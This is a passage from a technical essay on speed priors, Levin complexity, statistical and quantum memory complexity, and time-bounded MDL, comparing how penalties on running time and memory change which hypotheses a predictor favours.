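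$$\sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Length counts twice in the original because a longer program is less likely to come up in the coin tosses and also gets fewer steps in each phase, so it finishes in a later, less probable phase. The original therefore penalizes slowness less, relative to length, than the variant does. Shortening a program by one bit makes up for a fourfold increase in running time under the original, but only a twofold increase under the variant.

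Their main theorem covers data from any distribution $\mu$ that is "estimable in polynomial time". This means that a program can compute the probability of a string of $n$ bits, to within a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The theorem limits the expected gap between the two distributions:

$$D_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{S_{Kt}(x_{1:n})}\right] = O(\log n).$$

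The proof uses the code that corresponds to $\mu$, in which a string $x$ takes about $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ bits. A decoder for that code, followed by the codeword for $x$, is a program that prints $x$. The codeword contributes a factor of about $\mu(x)$ to the program's weight, and the decoder's length contributes a constant factor. The decoder runs in polynomial time, so dividing by the running time reduces the weight by only a polynomial factor, whose logarithm is a multiple of $\log n$. For example, if printing $n$ bits takes $n^3$ steps, running time adds $3\ln n$ to the gap, or about 41 for a million bits.

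A small gap means few extra errors. Suppose that each forecast incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let $L_S$ be the expected total loss over $n$ forecasts for someone who uses $S_{Kt}$, and $L_\mu$ the expected total for someone who knows $\mu$. Then

$$L_S - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}.$$

When the data contain no randomness, a forecaster who knows $\mu$ makes no errors, so $L_\mu$ is zero and the bound on the number of errors is $2D_n$, which grows no faster than $\log n$. With random data, the excess loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the excess per forecast approaches zero as $n$ grows. For the Solomonoff prior, the bound on $D_n$ is a constant instead of the logarithm that applies to $S_{Kt}$.

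The slow rule from the earlier example is 400 bits long and takes $2^{50}$ steps, so it contributes $2^{-450}$ to $S_{Kt}$. A predictor using $S_{Kt}$ therefore makes at most 450 wrong guesses over the million-bit string, compared with at most 400 under the Solomonoff prior.

For the original speed prior, Filan and colleagues proved the same logarithmic limit for deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. Their method fails for random data. A program that prints the results of $n$ fair coin tosses needs about $n$ bits to specify them, and the original prior counts those bits twice. The second count adds the entropy of the data to the bound on $D_n$. For fair coin tosses this is $n \ln 2$, which grows as fast as the number of forecasts, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

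This doesn't prove that the original prior predicts random data badly, though Filan and colleagues suspect that the better bound is false for it. Counting length twice roughly squares the probabilities. If the same happened to individual forecasts, a coin that lands on 1 one time in five would get odds of 1 to 16 instead of 1 to 4, and the forecast for a 1 would be about 6 per cent instead of 20. The most likely outcome would stay the same, but someone betting on the probabilities would lose money.

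No later paper appears to have settled the question, but work on making the prior usable has continued. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction (2020)* adapts the speed prior for quantum algorithms by restricting it to programs of a fixed length and a finite running time. A computer can evaluate this version exactly, but its values are not guaranteed to converge to those of the full speed prior.

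### The cost of computing a speed prior

Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors can be computed to any desired accuracy. To approximate one, we run FAST until the unfinished programs could no longer change the result much. Under the original prior, all the phases after phase $k$ contribute at most $2^{-k}$ in total. The value for a string of $n$ bits may be as small as about $2^{-2n}$, so we need roughly $2n$ phases. These take on the order of $2^{2n}$ steps, or about a trillion for a 20-bit string.

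The variant takes much longer to compute. It counts length only once, so many long programs could each add a little. In the worst case, there are $2^{k+1}$ programs of $k+1$ bits that each finish in $k+1$ steps, and together they contribute $1/(k+1)$. Making that small compared with $2^{-n}$ takes about $2^n$ phases, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases. For 20 bits, that means around a million phases and a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits. The method of Filan and colleagues therefore takes exponential time for the original prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. They don't know how much time a better method could save.

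They prove that no method can compute either prior in polynomial time, even approximately. The proof for the variant adapts Putnam's argument against computable predictors. Suppose a polynomial-time method existed. Then we could also build Putnam's sequence in polynomial time, by always choosing the next bit to be the one to which the method gives the lower probability. The loss bound implies that the predictor makes only a logarithmic number of errors on this sequence, but it is wrong about every bit, so no such method exists.

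Any predictor that eventually learns every sequence in such a class must use more computation than the class allows, which is also why the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. Counting running time makes the calculation possible in principle, but it is still infeasible for long strings.

Filan and colleagues show that if some program prints a sequence in polynomial time, we can also evaluate the original prior on that sequence in polynomial time, because FAST soon reaches that program. The variant still takes exponential time on such sequences, but it has a guarantee for random data that the original lacks.

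### What running time changes in the example

The three programs from the earlier example show how much the logarithm matters. The table below gives their scores in bits, where lower is better. The last column uses a much harsher rule that adds a full bit for every step.

| Program | Levin complexity, $\lvert p\rvert + \log_2 t$ | Original speed prior, $2\lvert p\rvert + \log_2 t$ | One bit per step, $\lvert p\rvert + t$ |
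|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,048,596 | 2,097,172 | 2,097,152 |
| Slow rule | 450 | 850 | about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Quick rule | 925 | 1,825 | about 34 million |

Under Levin complexity, the slow rule's lead over the quick rule shrinks only from 500 bits to 475, although the slow rule takes 34 million times as long. It would have to run for $2^{525}$ steps for the two to score equally. Under the original speed prior, its lead grows to 975 bits because that prior counts length twice.

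A logarithmic penalty changes the ranking only when two programs have nearly the same length. Suppose one program runs for two weeks and another finishes in a hundredth of a second. The first takes about 120 million times as long, which adds 27 bits to its penalty relative to the second. At eight bits per character, the faster program scores better only if it is at most three characters longer. Levin complexity therefore does not suit someone who thinks two weeks of computing should count heavily against a hypothesis.

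### Is a logarithm the right penalty?

The strongest reason for taking the logarithm of running time comes from search. If we know only that a program exists, we have to try about $2^{|p|}$ others to find it, running each for about $t$ steps. The total effort is $2^{|p|} \times t$, whose logarithm is $|p| + \log_2 t$. Levin complexity is the logarithm of the effort needed to find the string by blind search. Strictly speaking, it combines a program's running time with part of the time needed to find the program.

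That makes it a natural measure of how hard a string is to produce, but gives no reason to think that harder strings are less likely to occur. We need Schmidhuber's machine with limited resources, or some other link between the resources a computation uses and the probability of its output, to draw that conclusion.

The logarithm also makes the choice of computer matter less. If one computer takes ten times as many steps as another for every program, each score rises by 3.3 bits and the ranking stays the same. If the penalty were a fixed number of bits per step, it would grow tenfold. Some simple designs, such as a machine with only one tape, can square the running time. That would double the logarithm, bringing the slow rule to 500 bits and the quick rule to 950.

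Neither argument determines the rate exactly. We could use the weight $2^{-|p|}/t^c$ for another constant $c$, which would multiply the logarithm by $c$. In the example, the quick rule overtakes the slow rule once $c$ exceeds 20, and the table overtakes the quick rule only when $c$ is above 209,000. The proof by Filan and colleagues would still work for any fixed $c$, since a power of a polynomial is also a polynomial. The errors would remain logarithmic in $n$, but with a larger constant.

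A penalty proportional to the number of steps gives a different result. In the last column of the table, the list of a million bits scores better than both rules. The slow rule scores best when the penalty is below about one bit per 2.25 trillion steps, and the quick rule scores best between that and one bit per 31 steps. With a higher penalty, the best description copies out the data without finding a pattern, so it doesn't help predict what comes next.

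Filan and colleagues explain in general terms why this happens. Their guarantee holds because $S_{Kt}(x)$ is at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. Printing $n$ bits takes at least $n$ steps, so a penalty of one bit per step would make the factor at least $2^n$. A prior that treats all $n$-bit strings as equally likely also satisfies that weaker condition, yet it never learns anything. The size of the penalty also matters to people who hope that a speed prior would suppress harmful predictors, since a mild penalty might leave them in place and a severe one might also suppress good predictors.

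Another option is to use running time only to choose among programs that are already about as short as possible. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions (2026)* proposes such a measure for use in cryptography. It is the smallest running time among descriptions whose length is within a given margin of the minimum. If the slow rule is the shortest program for its string and the margin is less than 500 bits, the quick rule doesn't qualify, however fast it is.

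### Recent uses of Levin's measure

Researchers still use Levin's measure, mostly to study how hard something is to produce. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity (2026)* uses both the original measure and a version for programs that can make random choices as they run. In *The Value of a Prompt*, Pass (2026) applies the idea to large language models, which can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. He wants to measure how much a hint is worth when the model might reach the same answer without it by reasoning for longer.

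His measure replaces the universal computer with the language model itself. Suppose that the model has written $t$ tokens of reasoning, and that it would now give a particular answer with probability $g$. The cost in bits is

$$-\log_2 g + \log_2 \kappa(t),$$

where $\kappa(t)$ is the price of that much computation. The first term takes the place of program length and the second is Levin's charge for time. Pass takes the lowest value over all the points at which the model could have stopped thinking, and then the median over many runs. The value of a hint is the number of bits by which it lowers this median. A hint worth $b$ bits means that getting the answer without it typically costs $2^b$ times as much.

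If each attempt uses an amount $\kappa$ of computation and succeeds with probability $g$, we need $1/g$ attempts on average, for an expected total of $\kappa/g$. The formula is the logarithm of this total. For example, the expected total is 800 tokens' worth of computation whether each attempt uses 100 tokens' worth and has a one-in-eight chance of success, or uses 400 and has a one-in-two chance.

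Pass tried the measure on twelve school mathematics problems, using a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 64 runs per problem with and without a hint, which was the first step of a correct solution. In six of the problems, the hint had a positive value at all three points of the distribution that he checked. In five of those six, it made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer immediately, so it would have scored as harmful on a measure that ignored computation. When the model could think first, the hint reduced the thinking it needed to reach a good answer. In some cases the hint kept a substantial advantage even when Pass gave thinking far less weight, which suggests that it also steered the model towards the answer. Twelve problems are too few to say how common these effects are, and Pass offers them only as an illustration. He also notes that Levin's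 formula is just one way to combine probability and computation, which he chose because it is simple and its value has an exact meaning.

Pass's measure scores an answer without indicating whether it is true. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask what we should believe about future progress in compression. Suppose we compress some data while slowly raising the limit on running time. Now and then a shorter program becomes available and the description length drops. They ask how much more progress we should expect, given the drops so far.

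How much further progress to expect in finding a shorter description depends on the prior. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare the Solomonoff prior and the speed prior with a simple prior that depends only on the length of the data. Under the Solomonoff and length-based priors, the chance of another drop in description length falls exponentially with the time since the last one, on a scale measured in bits of complexity. Given the same history, we should expect considerably more progress under the Solomonoff prior than under the length-based one. Under the speed prior, the expected progress is close to zero. Anyone who holds that prior should assume that the best description found so far is final, because a better one that took much longer to run would have almost no weight.

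This result seems like a serious drawback for science, where long calculations sometimes reveal a simple law behind untidy data. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute part of it to the running times in their theory. One more bit on their scale can mean moving from one busy beaver number to the next, and even the logarithm of such a number can be huge.

They also ran experiments with three simple kinds of computer. They tried about 120 million programs on a system that rewrites strings of letters, about 34 million on a row of cells that follows a fixed rule, and about 2.3 billion in a minimal programming language, running each for up to 100,000 steps. The speed prior's pessimism was milder than in the theory, especially for the row of cells, where every program needs a long warm-up and so none is much faster than the others. The step limit keeps the logarithm of the running time below 17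 bits.

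## The case for counting scratch memory

A penalty on running time is the same for a program that uses a huge amount of memory and one that reuses a few memory cells, if both take the same number of steps. Some physicists who study complex systems instead judge simplicity by memory, calling a model simpler if it needs to store less information about the past to predict the future.

Gu, Wiesner and colleagues (2011), in *Occam's Quantum Razor*, directly interpret Occam's razor as a preference for the model that requires less input when two models make identical predictions. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling apple from its present position and velocity. A rival model could make the same predictions but also require the apple's colour, or its whole earlier path. We dismiss the rival because the extra input is unnecessary.

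Their other example is a box with two switches. At each step, a mechanism picks one switch at random and flips it, and the box outputs 0 if the switches match and 1 if they don't. A model that tracks both switches has to store two bits. But every flip turns a match into a mismatch or the reverse, so the output alternates, and a model can predict it by storing only the last output, which is one bit.

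### Causal states and statistical complexity

To find the least that a predictor must remember, we sort all possible pasts into groups. Two pasts belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2).$$

These groups are called causal states. A predictor needs to know which causal state the process is in, but nothing else about the past. If the process spends a share $\pi_s$ of its time in causal state $s$, the average information needed to record the state is

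$$C = -\sum_s \pi_s \log_2 \pi_s.$$

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced this quantity, the statistical complexity, in 1989. No model with non-quantum memory can reproduce the process exactly while storing less.

A process that never changes has one causal state, so its statistical complexity is zero. A fair coin also has zero statistical complexity, because past flips don't help predict future ones. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has two equally common causal states and a statistical complexity of one bit. The measure is therefore low for both perfect order and pure noise, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is highest for noise.

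The 2026 paper *Causal memory and structural complexity of correlated quantum sequences* distinguishes the amount of information in a memory from the memory's size. It calls the size, $\log_2$ of the number of causal states, the topological complexity. If a process spends 99 per cent of its time in one of two states, recording the state takes only 0.08 bits on average, but a single device still needs a full bit of memory to hold it.

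Both quantities set a minimum for what a model carries from one step to the next, though a program may need more scratch memory to work out each prediction. Neither quantity depends on the program's length. A clock that ticks once every $2^{40}$ seconds has a short program, but it needs 40 bits of memory to keep its place. If a coin's bias takes a thousand patternless bits to specify, its program is long but carries nothing from one toss to the next.

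### A coin in a box

Gu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a coin in a box. At each step, we shake the box, which turns the coin over with probability $p$, and then look at the result. The coin usually shows the same side as last time if $p$ is 0.1, and the other side if $p$ is 0.9.

For any $p$ except 1/2, the last result affects the odds of the next one, and earlier results add no further information. There are two causal states, one for each side of the coin. They are equally common, so an optimal classical predictor stores exactly one bit. At $p = 1/2$ the two states merge and the predictor stores nothing.

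Program length hardly changes between these cases, because the programs differ only in the value of $p$, and stating 0.49 takes only a few more bits than stating 0.5. But the memory requirement jumps from zero to one bit as soon as $p$ moves away from 1/2, and stays at one bit however far it moves.

Most of the stored bit can be useless. The information that the past contains about the future is called the excess entropy, and for the coin it is

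$$E = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.49$ this is about 0.0003 bits. Remembering the last result then reduces the log loss by only about 290 bits over a million observations, but a classical predictor still has to store a whole bit to get that reduction.

### Less memory with quantum states

Gu and colleagues found a way to store less. A classical memory has to record the last result in full, even if it barely changes the odds. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a state that combines 0 and 1, and two such states can overlap so that no measurement reliably tells them apart. The quantum model uses overlapping states for the two sides of the coin:

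$$|S_0\rangle = \sqrt{1-p}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{p}\,|1\rangle, \qquad |S_1\rangle = \sqrt{p}\,|0\rangle + \sqrt{1-p}\,|1\rangle.$$

Measuring $|S_0\rangle$ gives 0 with probability $1-p$ and 1 with probability $p$, which are the right probabilities for the output that follows a 0. In the full procedure, the memory interacts with a fresh qubit at each step. Measuring one of the two gives the output and leaves the other in the right state for the next step.

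The closer $p$ is to 1/2, the more the states overlap and the less information the memory contains. Its entropy is

$$C_q = -\lambda_+\log_2\lambda_+ - \lambda_-\log_2\lambda_-, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \tfrac12 \pm \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

| Probability of turning over, $p$ | Classical memory (bits) | Quantum memory (bits) | Excess entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
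| 0.4 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin is one example of a general result. Gu and colleagues prove that a quantum model can store less than the best classical model whenever the classical model stores more than the excess entropy. The classical model does so if two different causal states can produce the same output and then lead to the same next state. The coin meets this condition because its earlier side no longer matters once it has shown a 0, so the model erases information it had to store a moment before.

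The quantum model still needs one whole qubit for a single coin, and storage shrinks only if we compress the memories of many coins together. At $p = 0.4$, the memories of ten coins contain less than one bit of quantum information in total. The quantum model makes the same predictions as the classical one, so it doesn't reduce the log loss.

Experimenters have since built such models with photons. In *Experimental quantum processing enhancement in modelling stochastic processes*, Palsson, Gu and colleagues (2016) measured a memory of 0.05 ± 0.01 bits for a process equivalent to the coin whose classical minimum is one bit. They had to measure the memory and prepare it again after each step, so the device did not run continuously. In *Single-shot quantum memory advantage in the simulation of stochastic processes* (2018), a single qubit replaced three causal states, which saves space even when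 running only one copy of the model.

The gap between classical and quantum memory can also grow without limit. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing quantum dimensionality reduction for non-Markovian stochastic simulation*, studied a process that emits ticks at random, with odds that vary over a cycle of $N$ steps. An exact classical model must remember its place in the cycle, which takes $\log_2 N$ bits, but a quantum model needs only one qubit for any $N$. They ran the quantum model on cycles of three to eight steps, two steps at a time. Despite noise in the apparatus, its predictions were closer to the true odds than any one-bit classical model's.

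### Which process is simpler?

*The Ambiguity of Simplicity* (Aghamohammadi, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2016) shows that quantum memory reduces the requirements of some processes proportionally more than others, which can change their order from simple to complex. The paper considers the Ising chain, a standard model of a magnet in which each atom in a line points up or down and tends to agree with its neighbours. When the line is read from one end to the other, each atom's direction depends only on that of the atom before it, much as in the coin example.

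Heat makes the atoms more random. As temperature rises, the classical memory requirement keeps rising towards one bit, because the last atom always has some slight effect. The quantum requirement first rises, then falls towards zero as that effect weakens. With the settings that Aghamohammadi and colleagues used, it peaks at a temperature of about 1.63, measured in units of the coupling strength between neighbours. Above that temperature, a hotter chain is more complex by the classical measure but simpler by the quantum one. *The classical-quantum divergence of complexity in modelling spin chains* (2015) concludes that the same system may look very complex or extremely simple, depending on whether the observer can reason quantum mechanically.

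Aghamohammadi and colleagues show that, for some pairs of chains, no improvement to the quantum models could restore the original order. No model of any kind can store less than the excess entropy, so if one chain's excess entropy is larger than the quantum memory already achieved for the other, the first chain will always need more quantum memory.

They also prove that such reversals are unavoidable. The coin with $p = 0.4$ needs 1 bit of memory classically and 0.08 bits quantum mechanically. For any amount of memory, there is a process that needs exactly that amount on both measures. A process that needs half a bit on both is therefore simpler than the coin classically but more complex quantum mechanically. The same construction works for every process that needs less memory quantum mechanically than classically, so if any such process exists, some pairs must reverse order.

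*Error-tolerant witnessing of divergences in classical and quantum statistical complexity* (Ghafari, Gu and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which some pairs of temperatures of an Ising chain were ordered one way by classical memory and the opposite way by quantum memory. Earlier experiments had mostly ignored the possibility that an imperfect device was simulating a slightly different and simpler process. This experiment allowed for it by working out which chain the device actually simulated and comparing the device's memory with the classical minimum for that chain. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from processes to strategies that respond to what happens around them.

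### How memory limits time, and time limits memory

A program's running time $t$ limits the number of cells $m$ that it can fill, but there is also a limit in the other direction. A deterministic program that halts can never return to an earlier configuration, since it would then repeat itself forever. With $m$ bits of scratch memory, it has at most $2^m$ possible memory contents, multiplied by the number of places it can be in its program and on its tapes. Ignoring that factor, we get

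$$\log_2 m \;\le\; \log_2 t \;\le\; m.$$

The middle term is Levin's penalty for running time. A penalty equal to the logarithm of memory is therefore never much larger than Levin's, and a penalty of one bit per cell is never much smaller. For the slow rule in the earlier example, the logarithmic memory penalty is 12 bits, Levin's is 50, and the per-cell penalty is 4,096.

A logarithmic time penalty therefore restricts memory only weakly. Anyone who wants a stronger restriction has to charge for memory separately.

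Counting memory also changes which program looks wasteful. If each cell adds one bit to the score, the slow rule scores about 4,500, the quick rule 263,000 and the table just over a million. The table beats the slow rule only if each cell adds more than 257 bits. The quick rule never has the lowest score, because it is longer than the slow rule and uses more memory, though a severe enough time penalty would have favoured it.

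### How little memory a long computation needs

Computer scientists long suspected that some computations of $t$ steps need nearly $t$ cells of memory. In 1975, Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that about $t/\log t$ cells are always enough. Fifty years later, Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced this to a constant times

$$\sqrt{t \log t}.$$

If we ignore the constants, a computation of $2^{50}$ steps needs at most about 22 trillion cells by the older result and about 237 million by the new one. Williams proved the theorem for Turing machines with several tapes, which are idealised computers that can move only one cell at a time along each tape.

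The proof cuts the computation into blocks of $b$ steps. What happens in a block depends only on the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the latest contents of the stretches of tape it will visit. Each of these comes from an earlier block, which depends on still earlier ones, so the whole computation forms a tree about $t/b$ levels deep. The result at each node is about $b$ bits long.

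The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to follow one branch at a time and keep a result at every level. This takes about $b \times t/b = t$ cells, so it saves nothing. Williams used a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz had published the year before, which reuses the same working space at every level. It needs about

$$b + \frac{t}{b}\log b$$

cells. With small blocks the second term is large, and with large blocks the first is. The two balance when $b$ is about $\sqrt{t\log t}$, which gives the theorem.

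The method takes longer because it recomputes the same blocks instead of storing them. The program grows by only a fixed number of bits, however, since one set of instructions for rerunning blocks works for every program on a given type of machine. For the quick rule, the formula gives roughly 29,000 cells instead of 262,144, again ignoring constants. The same hypothesis about the data can therefore have two programs of nearly equal length, a fast one that uses a lot of memory and a slow one that uses much less.

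Williams does not know how to extend the theorem to computers that can jump to any memory address, as real ones do, unless the addresses follow a pattern that is easy to compute in advance. His argument also does not cover quantum machines, or machines that toss coins and may occasionally err. For these, *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) proves a weaker bound of $t/\sqrt{\log t}$, which reduces the memory for $2^{50}$ steps by a factor of only about seven.

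### Storing results to save steps

We can also use more memory to save time. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to their neighbours. The obvious program updates the whole grid one step at a time. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm instead stores each block of cells it processes, together with what the centre of the block will later become. When the same block appears again anywhere on the grid, Hashlife looks up the stored result and skips the steps in between.

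Hashlife's store is scratch memory because the program builds it while running. Chess programs, by contrast, often come with a table of solved endgames that somebody has already built, and that table counts towards the program's size. Sunehag treats building such a table and consulting it as separate tasks.

A stored result is worth its space only if we need it often enough. Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, derive a break-even rule for databases that answer questions by logical deduction. In simplified form, we should store an answer if the number of times we expect to use it, multiplied by the steps saved each time, exceeds the number of extra steps we would accept to save the space it takes up. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 steps to derive and 50 bits to store, and we would do 100 extra steps to save one bit. We should then store the answer if we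 expect to use it more than five times.

An engineer can use this rule to decide which answers to keep, but it is irrelevant to whether those answers are true. Similarly, Hashlife and the step-by-step program use the same law for the grid, and discovering Hashlife gave nobody a reason to change their mind about which grids obey that law.

### More probable, or only cheaper?

Statistical complexity is defined for a process whose probabilities we already know. Every exact model of that process makes the same forecasts, so choosing the one with the smallest memory can't change what we expect to happen. That choice may not identify the real mechanism either. In the example by Gu and colleagues, the box contains two switches, although a model with one bit of memory reproduces its output.

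Memory can affect our forecasts only if we use it to compare processes that predict different things. We could multiply each program's weight $2^{-|p|}$ by a factor that falls as the program uses more memory. As with running time, this is consistent with the rules of probability, but we need a reason to think that processes with small memories are more probable.

Physics gives a partial reason to count scratch memory. A system's past can affect its future only through its present state, so whatever produces the data must store at least the excess entropy. Memory is therefore tied more closely to the source of the data than the number of steps in a simulation is. But this argument only sets a minimum amount of memory for each process. It doesn't imply that processes with a low minimum are more common. That would require a further assumption, such as that a machine with limited memory computes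 the world.

Counting memory also means choosing between classical and quantum memory, which is a further difficulty. Aghamohammadi and colleagues point out that a prior based on classical memory could favour one model while a prior based on quantum memory favoured its rival. They suggest that appeals to physical simplicity "may be fundamentally subjective". Program length also depends on the choice of computer, but switching between a classical and a quantum computer changes it by at most a constant, because a classical computer can run any quantum program given enough time. The difference between classical and quantum memory has no such limit, as the process with a cycle of $N$ steps shows.

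The effect of a memory penalty would depend on its size. At one bit per cell, it would halve the prior odds of a coin with $p = 0.49$ relative to a fair coin, and a few thousand observations would make up for that. It would penalize hypotheses about large worlds far more, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because simulating them could take a vast amount of memory.

Memory matters to anyone who has to run the model. *Quantum-Enhanced Inference of Conditional Future Probabilities with Reduced Memory Cost* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers a forecaster who estimates the probability of an earthquake by simulating many possible futures. Running more simulations reduces the random error. But if the model has too little memory to distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, its estimates are also biased, and no number of simulations removes the bias.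 A forecaster with limited memory may therefore have to use a model they know is slightly wrong.

A memory penalty might also be justified if it helped learners generalize, whatever the world is like. Research on people seems a natural place to look for evidence. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) asked participants to learn melodies note by note, recall them and predict how they would continue. In their theory, people store a melody as a short program. For example, "start at D and go up three steps" replaces the notes D, E, F and G. Learners keep useful pieces of program in two libraries, one for the current melody and one for all melodies, so a pattern takes fewer bits to describe when it recurs.

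When participants made mistakes, they tended to simplify the melodies, and they responded more slowly where the theory placed the boundary between two pieces of program. The version with both libraries predicted their recall and continuations better than the alternatives, including a version with one library and models that store repeated strings of notes. In simulations, it also generalized best to new melodies, although its advantage over the version with one library disappeared when Zhou and colleagues made the penalty on length extremely large.

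In their theory, the "memory" limit applies to the length of the stored program, given what is already in the libraries. The "computation" limit applies to search, meaning how many candidate programs a learner can try and how far back they can revise earlier choices. The debate about scratch memory uses both words differently. The experiment therefore supports a role for description length and search time in human learning, but it did not test whether people also avoid programs that need a lot of scratch memory to run.

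## The case for setting a computing budget first

Zhou and colleagues treated limited computation as a fact about the people learning a melody, with no bearing on which melodies are likely. We can treat induction the same way. First we decide how many steps a forecaster can run, and then we choose the shortest description of the data among the models that run within that budget. Steps within the budget add nothing to a model's score. We exclude a model that needs more steps only because this forecaster can't run it, so its exclusion isn't evidence that it's false.

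Suppose the budget is $2^{30}$ steps, or about a billion. The slow rule from the earlier example needs $2^{50}$ steps, which exceeds the budget. The quick rule needs $2^{25}$ and the table $2^{20}$, so both qualify. The quick rule is the better choice because it is shorter, at 900 bits, while the table takes more than a million. Levin complexity instead ranks the slow rule first, 475 bits ahead of the quick rule.

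| Budget (steps) | Shortest program that fits | Length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2^{20}$ | none of the three | |
| From $2^{20}$ to just under $2^{25}$ | Table | about 1,048,576 |
| From $2^{25}$ to just under $2^{50}$ | Quick rule | 900 |
| $2^{50}$ or more | Slow rule | 400 |

### Time-bounded MDL

Finzi and colleagues give this approach a precise form that also covers random data. Take a source $X$ that produces strings of $n$ bits, and a limit of $T(n)$ steps. A program $P$ qualifies as a model if, within the limit, it can calculate the probability $P(x)$ of any given string and can also draw a random string with those probabilities. Time-bounded MDL selects the qualifying program $P^*$ that minimises

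$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big],$$

where the average is over the strings that the source might produce. These are the usual two parts of a description, and Finzi and colleagues give each part a name and a symbol:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P^*(X)\big].$$

They call $S_T$, the length of the best model, the "epiplexity" (short for epistemic complexity). It measures how much structure a forecaster with this budget can extract from the data. The time-bounded entropy, $H_T$, measures how much remains unpredictable to that forecaster.

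A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Raising the computing budget never increases the sum of the two, since every program that fitted the old budget also fits the new one, but epiplexity alone can rise or fall.

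### A short description that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The library JAX, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose a generator takes 300 bits to state and expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Someone with unlimited computation and a copy of the output could try every seed until one reproduced it, and then describe the output in about 428 bits.

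There are $2^{128}$ possible seeds. A billion computers that each tested a billion seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A forecaster who doesn't know the seed can hardly do better than guess each bit, so their description takes about a million bits, nearly all of it unpredictable remainder.

A penalty on running time wouldn't capture this difficulty, because the generator is fast. Anyone who knows the seed can write a 428-bit program that prints the string quickly, and even if it took $2^{30}$ steps, the string's Levin complexity would be at most 458 bits. Time-bounded MDL gives a different answer because it chooses a model for the source as a whole, before anyone knows which seed the source used. The obvious short model gives every seed the same probability. Drawing a string from this model is easy, since it only requires picking a seed and running the generator,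 but calculating the probability of a given string requires finding the seeds that produce it.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, for models that run in polynomial time,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon \;<\; H(X) \;\le\; n + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(X) \le c + n\varepsilon.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ limits how well any polynomial-time test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses. The lower limit on $H$ follows from the scarcity of short codewords. We can turn any model into a test by checking whether it compresses a string by more than $j$ bits. Coin tosses pass with probability at most $2^{-j}$, so the generator's output passes with probability at most $2^{-j} + \varepsilon$. Adding these probabilities for every $j$ from 0 to $n-1$ shows that the expected saving is less than $2 + n\varepsilon$ bits. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, a model can save on average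 only about two bits on a million-bit string.

The theorem assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which a computer can evaluate quickly but can't reverse quickly except in a negligible share of cases. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, the survey from October 2026, lists the security of cryptography among the field's unresolved questions. The theorem concerns seeds whose length grows without limit. To apply it to a 128-bit seed, we also have to assume that no attack on that particular generator is much faster than trying every seed.

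Time-bounded entropy depends on which programs exist, whether or not anyone knows them. If someone found a quick attack on the generator, the discovery would show that the entropy of its output had always been low.

### When a limited forecaster needs a longer model

A tight budget makes the pseudorandom generator's output look more random, but it can also make data look more structured. In the Game of Life, the grid of cells whose simulation Hashlife speeds up, a forecaster with enough steps needs only a short program to predict the grid at any later time, because it can apply the rule over and over.

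If that many applications exceed the budget, the forecaster has to use the patterns that form on the grid. Blocks stay where they are, oscillators repeat, gliders travel, and guns produce gliders. Someone who knows these patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions can predict much of the later grid without working through every step. A catalogue of the patterns takes many more bits to state than the rule, and everything in it follows from the rule. It is therefore redundant if we count length alone, but it reduces the log loss for a forecaster with a limited budget.

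Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence by comparing a small budget with a much larger one. A system is emergent if the epiplexity for predicting one step is about the same under both budgets, but the difference for predicting many steps grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

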